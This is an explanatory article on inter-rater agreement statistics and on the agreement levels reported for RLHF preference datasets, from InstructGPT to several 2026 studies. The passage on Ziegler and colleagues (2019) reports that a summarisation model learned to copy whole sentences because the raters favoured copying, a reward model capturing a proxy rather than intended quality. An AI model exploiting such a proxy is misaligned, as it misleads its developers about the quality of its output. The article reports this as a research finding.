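# Inter-rater agreement statistics and what they reveal about preference datasets

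## What does an agreement statistic measure?

An inter-rater agreement statistic summarizes how often people who independently judge the same items reach the same judgment. Most of the common ones date from the 1950s to the 1970s, when researchers in psychology, medicine and content analysis (the systematic sorting of texts such as newspaper articles into categories) wanted to know whether a diagnosis or classification depended on who made it. AI developers now use the same statistics for preference datasets, which are collections of human judgments about which of two machine-written answers is better, a question on which people often disagree.

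### Comparison labels and reward models

Preference datasets are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method covered in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the standard version, a language model first learns from written examples to follow instructions. It then produces two answers to the same prompt, called a pair, and a person, called the rater, reads both and marks the better one. That mark is a comparison label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to choose. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores.

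Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so if both answers contain errors, the rater still picks one, and a reward model can still learn from the choice. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while the eight-point scale in early work by the AI company Anthropic had no midpoint and so ruled out ties. The developers who used that eight-point scale still reduced the grades to a plain A or B before they trained the reward model.

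Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how they relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents as the statistical basis of reward modeling:

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward scores of two answers to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. The left-hand side is the preference probability p, the chance that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the first answer. Training finds scores that make the raters' labels as probable as possible. p depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 62% when the first answer scores half a point higher, and about 88% when it scores two points higher. No finite gap brings p to 100%, so under this model some disagreement is normal on every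 pair. With a gap of two points, about 12 raters in 100 should still choose the lower-scoring answer.

### Why some pairs go to two raters

Because labels cost money, most items in large labeling projects get a label from only one person. A single label doesn't show whether a second rater would have chosen the same one. Projects therefore usually give a small subset of the items to several people, measure agreement on that subset, and use the result as an estimate for the whole collection. Artstein and Poesio's survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describes this as the most common use of agreement measures in the field.

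An agreement statistic is meant to show whether the labels reflect something about the items that other people would also see, or only the raters' quirks. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this property reproducibility and set conditions for measuring it. The raters must share one set of instructions and work without consulting each other. The doubly labeled items should be a random sample, or close to one, of the collection whose reliability is in question. The raters should also be ordinary enough that someone else could find similar ones. If raters discuss the hard cases and settle them by vote, the resulting agreement is useless as evidence of reproducibility.

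High agreement does not show that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, two raters who are both biased toward long answers will agree very often.

### Raw agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of answer pairs for which two raters choose the same answer. Suppose two raters label the same 100 pairs, writing A if they prefer the answer on the left of the screen and B if they prefer the one on the right.

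| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They match on 38 + 35 = 73 pairs and split on the other 27, so raw agreement is 73%.

When three or more raters judge each pair, raw agreement is usually calculated as Fleiss proposed in 1971, by counting matches among all combinations of two raters. Three raters who split two to one form three combinations, only one of which matches, so that pair scores one third. Raw agreement therefore differs from the share of pairs on which all raters agree. If three people choose by flipping coins, they all agree on 25% of pairs, but raw agreement is 50%. Anyone comparing datasets should check whether a published percentage refers to unanimity or raw agreement.

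Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance, and the share of these varies from one study to the next. Two people who choose at random match half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Chance matches also become more common when one option dominates. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of items belong in one category. Two people who assign categories at random in those proportions will match on 90.5% of items, so even an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the bottom of the scale has no useful meaning, since two people reach 0% only by disagreeing on every item, which independent raters hardly ever do.

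### Correcting for chance

Chance correction rescales raw agreement so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Writing Aₒ for observed agreement and Aₑ for expected agreement, the common form is

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, raters who match on 73% of pairs have achieved 23 of the 50 available percentage points, or 0.46. A negative value means they matched less often than chance would predict.

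The coefficient then depends on how Aₑ is defined. The definition usually imagines two raters who choose independently of each other and without regard to the answers. The well-known coefficients differ in the assumed probability that such a rater picks A.

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960 for two raters, bases expected chance agreement on how often each rater chose each option. Rater 1 chose A on 52 pairs and rater 2 on 51, so two raters choosing independently at random at those rates would be expected to agree on 0.52 × 0.51 + 0.48 × 0.49 = 0.5004 of the pairs. With observed agreement of 0.73, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5004) / (1 − 0.5004), or about 0.46.

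Scott's pi, from 1955, instead pools the labels from both raters. Of the 200 labels, 103 (51.5%) are A, so expected agreement is 0.515² + 0.485² = 0.50045, and pi is again about 0.46. Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled calculation to several raters. Despite its name, it generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and many studies that report a "kappa" for three or more raters are reporting a many-rater pi.

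Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters and two options, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a compact version:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_A × n_B)

In this formula n is the number of labels, d the number of pairs on which the raters differ, and n_A and n_B the number of labels for each option. The example gives 1 − 199 × 27 / (103 × 97) = 0.462. Alpha is Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. In both, the expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ, but only pi is calculated as if the first label were put back before the second draw. With 200 labels the difference appears only in the third decimal. It is larger in Krippendorff's example, where two observers agree on six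 of ten items and alpha is 0.095, while pi would be 0.048. Alpha also works with graded labels, any number of raters and missing labels, which helps when different people label different pairs.

The choice of coefficient hardly matters in the 100-pair example, but it matters more when raters have opposite biases. Suppose rater 1 chooses the left-hand answer on 70 of 100 pairs, rater 2 chooses it on only 30, and they match on 60. In all 40 disagreements, rater 1 must then have chosen left and rater 2 right. Pi pools the two raters' choices, which are evenly split between left and right, so expected agreement is 50% and pi is 0.20. Kappa uses each rater's own rates. Because the raters' biases conflict, expected agreement falls to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and kappa is higher for the same labels, at 0.31.

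Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as disqualifying, because systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliable data and should not raise the coefficient. Artstein and Poesio are less critical. They compare the raters to an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who seldom agree. When both recommend buying, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two like-minded analysts. Kappa therefore has some bearing on how far to trust the labels on which raters agree. But Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for judging a whole labeling procedure, and that seems the right choice for preference data. When a pair gets its only label from whichever rater is available, a habit of choosing the left-hand response damages the label no matter which rater has it.

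Another coefficient, S, dates from 1954 and is very simple. Its expected agreement is one divided by the number of options, so it is always 50% for a two-way choice. The last column of the table below uses an example from Artstein and Poesio, in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both people label 20 utterances as statements and 50 as requests. They disagree on the other 30, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other.

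| Coefficient | Source of expected agreement | 100 pairs above (raw agreement 73%) | Opposite habits (60%) | Utterances (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Number of options | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi (Fleiss' kappa for several raters) | Pooled record of all raters | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own record | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled record, corrected for small samples | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

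A second source of divergence is that requests are more common than statements among the utterances, which raises expected agreement above 50% for every coefficient except S. When one category is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though raters mostly agree. Gwet's coefficients AC1 and AC2 address this problem.

### The shortcut for balanced two-way labels

For comparison labels without ties, there is a conversion simple enough to do in one's head. If raters choose A and B equally often, expected agreement is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. Put that into the common form, with A now standing for raw agreement:

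kappa = (A − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2A − 1

So raw agreement of 73% becomes a kappa of 0.46, and 65% becomes 0.30. A kappa of 0.60 means that raters matched on 80% of pairs. Kappa here is also the share of pairs on which raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. For 73% agreement, that is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

The shortcut is reasonably accurate when the labels are only moderately imbalanced. Let q be the share of all labels that go to A. Pooled expected agreement is q² + (1 − q)², which equals ½ + 2(q − ½)². Because the distance from one half is squared, a moderate imbalance causes only a small error. At raw agreement of 73%, a 60–40 split between A and B lowers the coefficient only from 0.46 to 0.44, but a 70–30 split lowers it to 0.36, which makes the shortcut a poor approximation. If the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left, q should stay close to one half unless raters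 favor a side of the screen, so the shortcut usually works for comparison labels. It may not work if the letters stand for something fixed, such as the new model and the old one.

Allowing ties also changes how raw agreement converts to kappa. If raters use three options equally often, expected agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of about 0.60. A dataset with a tie button and one without can therefore have the same raw agreement but quite different kappas. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should state how they handled ties.

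### Weighted kappa for graded preferences

On a graded scale, a plain kappa is a blunt tool. If one rater marks "A much better" and another "A slightly better", that counts as a disagreement, exactly as if the second rater had marked "B much better". In 1968 Cohen proposed a weighted kappa that allows for degrees. The analyst assigns every combination of two grades a weight, from 0 for identical grades up to 1 for the worst clash, and computes

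weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

Expected disagreement is again calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Artstein and Poesio give an example with three categories, one of which lies halfway between the other two, much as a tie lies between "A better" and "B better". Two people label 100 items and differ on 12. Six of these disagreements are between the two outer categories and have weight 1, and six involve the middle category and have weight 0.5. Observed disagreement is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.09. Expected disagreement is 0.49, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.09/0.49 ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.80 without weights.

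On longer scales, analysts mostly set the weights by the distance between grades (linear weights) or by its square (quadratic weights), and the effect can be large. Alpha can be weighted in the same way. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on how each portrayed a political challenger, using a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". For the same ratings, alpha is 0.48 when every disagreement counts equally and 0.76 when the order of the grades counts, because most of the disagreements were only one grade apart and the weighting discounts those. A weighted figure from one dataset is therefore not comparable with an unweighted figure from another.

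On a preference scale, weighted kappa can give the smallest penalty to disagreements that flip a training label. On the eight-point scale without a tie, grades 1 to 4 favor A and grades 5 to 8 favor B. Two raters who mark 4 and 5 are one step apart, the smallest possible disagreement. Two who mark 1 and 4 are three steps apart, and quadratic weights count their disagreement nine times as much. But when the developer reduces the grades to A or B, the first pair of raters have given opposite labels and the second pair have given the same one. Weighted kappa is informative when the reward model learns from the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Otherwise, a plain kappa or alpha computed on the reduced grades is more relevant.

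### What counts as high agreement

Is 0.46 good? Published studies mostly answer with one of two conventions.

The more generous one comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The right-hand column below shows the raw agreement equivalent to each of their bands for balanced two-way labels, calculated with the shortcut.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Raw agreement, balanced two-way labels |
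|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 90–100% |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these cut-offs. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and presented them as benchmarks for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. The labels have since become standard far outside neurology.

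Content analysts use stricter thresholds. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested treating values above 0.80 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions only. Computational linguists adopted these thresholds in the 1990s, and Artstein and Poesio trace how the field lost Krippendorff's caution in the process. He had described the 0.67 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 he was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". For balanced two-way labels, 0.67 corresponds to raw agreement of about 83%, and 0.80 to 90%.

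So the two raters in the example, at 0.46, have "moderate" agreement by one convention, while by the other their agreement is far too low to support even a tentative conclusion. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since with only 100 pairs the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.63 and covers parts of three Landis-Koch bands. Testing whether a coefficient differs from zero does not help much, because raters who agree more than chance would predict may still be far too unreliable to use. Hayes and Krippendorff prefer to estimate the risk that the true value lies below the minimum acceptable for the purpose. For their newspaper ratings, with alpha at 0.76, that risk was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

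Neither convention's thresholds were set with preferences in mind. A patient either has multiple sclerosis or does not, so when two neurologists differ, at least one of them is wrong. Content analysts write detailed instructions so that any trained reader will put a given text in the same category, and they read low agreement as a sign that the instructions or the readers have failed. When raters compare two answers to a prompt, one may want brevity and another detail, so both can read carefully, follow the instructions and still choose differently.

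## What agreement have preference datasets reported?

When two people independently compare pairs of general chatbot answers, they often choose the same answer in roughly 60% to 75% of pairs. With balanced labels and no ties, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.20 to 0.50. Published agreement rates range more widely, from below 50% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in method, such as whose choices the researchers compared, how many options the raters had, and whether ties counted.

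### InstructGPT's two groups of raters

One of the best-known figures comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built in 2022 by applying RLHF to its older model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. To screen applicants, the researchers checked how often each one agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both. They also graded the applicants' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because the researchers wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content in many areas.

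For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and OpenAI then extracted every pair from the ranking. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced about ten times as many pairs or more. OpenAI encouraged contractors to give two answers the same rank when the answers seemed similar in quality. Most comparisons went to only one contractor.

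These screened contractors, the "training labelers", agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired "held-out labelers" from the same vendors, without a screening test, to check whether the models pleased people who had produced none of the training data. The held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with the 73 ± 4% agreement between researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' (2020) study of text summaries. They call their own rates "quite high", but later in the paper they write that the labelers "disagree with each other on many examples". Both descriptions are fair, since the shortcut gives about 0.45 for the first group and 0.55 for the second, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

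Ouyang and colleagues don't explain alongside the figures why the unscreened group agreed more, so any explanation is inference. The 4.7-point gap is larger than the two margins of error combined, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But those margins may be too narrow if they were calculated as if each pair were a separate judgment, because a rater who misreads one answer out of nine can get eight pairs wrong at once.

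The most likely explanation is that the two groups compared different answers, since people agree more easily when one answer is clearly worse. Most of the training comparisons used answers from OpenAI's supervised models, from the stage before reinforcement learning, and such answers are often close in quality. The held-out labelers worked on evaluations that compared different models, and in some of these one model was much better. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time.

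The instructions also differed. Raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, for which they had written guidance on how to trade these off against helpfulness. OpenAI kept revising its instructions during the project, which could have made the training labels less uniform.

Both explanations depend on the 72.6% coming from training comparisons. If OpenAI measured both groups on the same evaluation, the screening test could explain the difference, since it may have selected a more varied team. The two percentages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and they aren't evidence that screening raters is pointless.

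### New labels for Anthropic's data

Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, from 2022, has only one label per pair. Its creators, Bai and colleagues, reported 63% agreement between themselves and their raters. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues collected three new labels for each of 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the dataset. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and gave each person ten pairs. The text was blurry until a participant moved the mouse over it, so the software could record which words each person read, in what order and for how long.

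Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. Because the raters favored neither the first nor the second answer, chance agreement was about 50%, and this alpha implies raw agreement of about 62.5%. The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time, only nine percentage points better than a coin flip. The sample excluded the longest tenth of the items, so agreement on very long answers might be different.

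The reading records also suggest that disagreement came more from hard choices than from careless reading. Raters who disagreed read almost the same share of the words as raters who agreed (57% against 58%). They also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers.

But the evidence is only correlational, and it is somewhat mixed because raters who agreed were more likely to return to a passage at least once. Reading through a small moving window is also unusual, and some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

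### Predicting someone else's choice and repeating one's own

Some agreement figures come from raters who predicted another person's preferences. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is a test of emotional intelligence built from 200 conversations that 11 people had with chatbots. At each turn, the participant compared three replies: the chatbot's original reply, a second reply it wrote after the participant's feedback, and one the participant wrote. In a pilot study, three other people read seven of these conversations and predicted the participant's choices.

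The first and second raters made the same prediction on 61.2% of comparisons, the first and third on 49.1%, and the second and third on 62.6%. The kappas were 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23, so the first and third raters agreed no more often than expected by chance. Raters with the same tastes could still disagree, because they may form different impressions of what a stranger wants and some people are better at guessing. The three raters correctly predicted 50%, 72% and 63% of the participants' real choices. All these figures are rough because they come from only seven conversations.

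One rater in the pilot had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, the rater's predictions matched their own original choices on only 60% of the comparisons.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They were more consistent when they had first marked an answer "much better" (34 of 46 comparisons, or 73.9%) than when they had marked it "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

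Still, self-agreement is a useful benchmark for agreement between people. If people repeat only about two thirds of their own choices, then two people who agree on two thirds of pairs may not have different tastes. Much of their disagreement could come from the inconsistency each would show if they judged the same pairs again.

### Ties, tasks and who does the rating

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports higher agreement when ties are excluded. Two Prolific raters read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". They agreed on 47.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.189. On the subset without ties, agreement was 65.1% and kappa was 0.304.

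A raw agreement of 47.4% is above chance, which was only about 35% because raters had three options. The two results still differ after correcting for chance. With a tie button, raters can also disagree when one sees a slight advantage and the other sees none. Removing the ties also removes many of the pairs on which raters were least sure.

A tie option doesn't always lead to low agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, three PhD students labeled 300 pairs with a tie option and agreed almost 80% of the time. If they used the three options equally often, that would be a kappa of about 0.70. One guess is that they agreed more because they had similar educational backgrounds and because each pair contained answers from two different language models, which may have differed noticeably in quality. The Prolific raters, by contrast, were told to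 ignore whether the system had completed the user's task, which removed one of the easier grounds for choosing.

Agreement also depends on the task. In a study in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Agreement was 56.0%, with an alpha of 0.118, and was as low as 51.5% in one breakdown of the results. This is not very surprising, since how persuasive people find an argument depends partly on what they already believe.

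Raters of dementia-care dialogues agreed much more often. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs using three labels. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, and their alpha, which took the order of the labels into account, was 0.59. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts who compared long research reports reached 71.4% agreement.

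In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) asked people to listen to a recording and choose the better of two captions. Some captions are plainly wrong, such as one that mentions a snoring person when the recording contains a buzzing insect. Fleiss' kappa was still only 0.41 to 0.45, about the same as for the research reports. When both captions in a pair are right, or both are wrong, raters have to choose on wording or detail.

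### Answers chosen to bring out disagreement

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, the largest of the recent datasets, with 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. More than 2,500 of its sets of answers have labels from at least ten people, so anyone can calculate agreement from the public data. The result would not be directly comparable with a figure from two-way choices, because raters chose from four answers, which lowers chance agreement to 25%.

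The way Zhang and colleagues picked the answers matters even more. They first tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that sets of four answers from the same model expressed very similar values. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned toward traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", and they used this method to build the dataset.

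In most preference datasets, then, raters rarely get to choose between answers that reflect different values. They may agree or disagree about clarity, length or accuracy, but their agreement is little evidence of whether they share moral or political views. Community Alignment allows differences in those views to appear. This would not necessarily lower agreement, because although some people would split over values, there might also be fewer sets of nearly identical answers, on which choices are close to random.

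### The figures side by side

The last column of the table applies the shortcut 2A − 1 to the raw agreement in each study. These conversions do not come from the papers. A dash in that column means the shortcut does not apply or there is no raw agreement to convert.

| Study | Year | Whose choices were compared | Options and ties | Published figure | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (summaries) | 2020 | Researchers with each other | Tie rule unknown | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
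| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic helpful-harmless) | 2022 | Researchers with raters | Tie rule unknown | 63% | 0.26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Screened raters with each other | Rankings of 4–9 answers, ties allowed | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Unscreened raters with each other | Rankings, ties allowed | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| de Langis and colleagues | 2025 | Three new raters per pair | Two, no ties | Alpha 0.25 | – |
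| de Langis and colleagues | 2025 | New raters with original label | Two, no ties | 59% | 0.18 |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Three PhD students | Two plus tie | Almost 80% | – |
| Hegde and colleagues (audio captions) | 2025 | Three or four raters per pair | Two, ties allowed | Kappa 0.41 to 0.45 | – |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | 2026 | Two raters per pair | Two plus tie | 47.4%, kappa 0.189 | – |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | 2026 | Same raters | Ties removed | 65.1%, kappa 0.304 | 0.30 |
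| *STATe-of-Thoughts* (persuasiveness) | 2026 | Raters with each other | Two | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 | 0.12 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (dementia care) | 2026 | Three raters per pair | Three labels | Kappa 0.52, ordinal alpha 0.59 | – |
| Lv and colleagues (research reports) | 2026 | Three experts per pair | Two | 71.4%, kappa 0.428 | 0.43 |
| Lubrano and colleagues | 2026 | Three raters predicting a participant's choices | Two | 49.1% to 62.6%, kappa −0.02 to 0.23 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
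| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | Each rater with self, three days later | Five-point scale, reduced to preferred side | 68.0% | 0.36 |

The shortcut comes within about 0.02 of the published coefficient in all four studies that report both a coefficient and raw agreement on two options. It is less certain for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues do not explain alongside their agreement rates how they treated ties. If ties counted as a third option and made up a tenth of the labels, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.53 instead of 0.45.

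The safest comparison is between the new labels for Anthropic's data and the no-tie result for the persona dialogues. Both studies recruited raters on Prolific, used two options and measured agreement between independent raters. The results are close, at about 62.5% and 65.1%, although dropping ties probably raised the second figure. A comparison of how much agreement varies with the task and the raters can also include the persuasiveness and research-report studies. Lv and colleagues kept only high-quality reports, so their 71.4% is more impressive than the same figure would be for pairs in which one report was clearly worse.

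Some other rows measure different things and are not directly comparable. Bai and colleagues' 63% measures how often raters choose as the researchers would, so its closeness to the agreement among de Langis and colleagues' raters is a coincidence. The AttuneBench figures measure prediction, and the memory study's 68% measures an individual's consistency. The two studies that report raw agreement with a tie button, at 47.4% and almost 80%, can be compared with each other but not with the results from two-way choices. For dementia care, the unweighted kappa of 0.52 is the one to compare with other kappas.

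The range of 60% to 75%, which *TaP* also uses as its point of comparison, is a reasonable guide to the agreement a developer should expect from hired raters. Five results in the table come from independent raters comparing fairly general chatbot answers or dialogues, if the persona study is counted only once, with ties excluded. Three of them fall inside the range (62.5%, 65.1% and 72.6%), while InstructGPT's unscreened raters (77.3%) and the PhD students (almost 80%) are above it. Agreement close to 80% is plausible when the raters are alike or the answers clearly differ in quality, and agreement in the 50s is plausible when the question is as personal as which argument is more convincing.

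## Do raters agree with the researchers who instruct them?

Raters can share a bias, so high agreement among them doesn't show that they applied the developer's intended standard. Some developers therefore label a sample of the data themselves and count how often their choices match the raters'.

Agreement between raters and researchers has varied widely. In a 2019 OpenAI project, the people who compared summaries agreed with each other more than with the researchers, and the model picked up a habit the researchers didn't want. A year later, OpenAI trained its raters much more closely, and they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In 2022, Anthropic deliberately gave its raters little guidance and found much lower agreement between them and its researchers.

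### A standard the raters made up themselves

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one task the model continued a book passage in a positive, happy tone, and in another it summarized Reddit posts. Scale AI supplied the raters. The researchers explained the tasks through short written instructions and up to about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves.

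Each rater picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would match 25% of the time. Five percent of the queries went to five raters each. After data collection, the researchers drew 100 of these queries and had two members of their team label each one. The table shows A, the rate at which two people picked the same text, with the chance-corrected value, (A − 0.25) / 0.75, in brackets.

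| Whose choices | Positive tone | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two hired raters | 38 ± 2% (0.17) | 46 ± 2% (0.28) |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% (0.49) | 61 ± 5% (0.48) |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired raters, but the appendix gives those figures as the agreement between two hired raters. Quoting the main text makes the summary raters seem to agree with the researchers more than they did.

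On the tone task, the hired raters seem to judge as the researchers do, but less carefully. If a hired rater chooses as a researcher would on a share c of the queries and guesses on the rest, then after chance correction, a researcher and a hired rater agree c times as much as two researchers do, and two hired raters agree c² times as much. For tone, chance-corrected agreement is 0.17 between hired raters and 0.49 between researchers, so c² is 0.17/0.49 and c is about 0.59. A researcher and a hired rater should therefore reach 0.59 × 0.49 = 0.29, which is raw agreement of about 47%. The observed 44% is well within the margin of error.

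The summaries don't fit this model. The same calculation predicts that a researcher and a hired rater will match on about 52% of queries, but they matched on only 38%. That shortfall is nearly three times the margin of error on the 38%. Guessing would have lowered agreement among the hired raters too, so they probably shared some preference that the researchers lacked.

The trained model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, which suggests that the raters favored copying. Hired raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts, and they preferred the post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate and takes very little time to check, so a rater who mainly looks for copying can work fast.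 The researchers concluded that the raters had judged a different kind of quality from the one intended.

Scale's quality control may have made this worse. A few trusted raters labeled a large set of queries. Scale tested its freelancers on the queries where several of these raters agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly. It only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own. A test like this removes careless people, but also rewards freelancers for sharing whatever habits the trusted raters have.

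### Training raters to judge as the researchers do

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cited this mismatch as a reason to change how they worked with raters. They again trained models to summarize Reddit posts, aiming for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters only because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

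The researchers first compared many summaries, both on their own and with a few hired raters, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New raters completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

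The researchers kept checking raters during the main work by giving each one 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. The researchers also occasionally labeled comparisons themselves. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call, and they fired the lowest-performing raters.

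Raters now chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was about 50%. The researchers left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

| Comparisons | Hired rater and researcher | Two researchers | Two hired raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both summaries from the same early model | 77 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% | – |
| All training data | 73 ± 3% | – | 72% |
| Main evaluation | 73 ± 3% | – | 73 ± 2% |
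| Hardest | about 65% | about 65% | – |
| Easiest | about 85% | about 80% | – |
| After discussion | – | about 95% | – |

The first row has the fairest comparison, because the researchers labeled that part of the data most heavily. The shortcut converts its agreement rates to kappas of 0.54 and 0.46. The margins are standard errors, so the four-point difference in agreement could easily be chance. It is also possible for hired raters to match a researcher more often than another researcher does, because someone who has learned the researchers' average judgment may match each of them better than a colleague with strong tastes of their own.

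The hired raters showed no sign here of applying a separate standard. They agreed with researchers about as often as with each other, and both rates were close to the agreement between researchers. Closer training of the raters is the obvious explanation, but it was not tested against a control group. Stiennon and colleagues also used better models and different recruits, and they stopped collecting labels continuously during model training, a practice that had made quality control difficult in 2019.

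The hardest comparisons were between two summaries written by the same RLHF-trained model with a lot of randomness in its word choice. The easiest were between a human-written summary and one from a model without RLHF training. The range for hired raters runs from 65% for the least proficient to 85% for the most proficient, so it reflects skill as well as difficulty. The researchers' own range of 65% to 80% is a cleaner measure of difficulty. A project could raise its agreement with researchers by 15 points just by checking easier items.

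### One rater or a majority

Stiennon and colleagues also tried combining labels. On comparisons with enough labels, a single hired rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters matched them 77%. Voting corrects some individual mistakes, though how many partly depends on how many of the pairs are near-ties. The researchers still collected only one label for most comparisons because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

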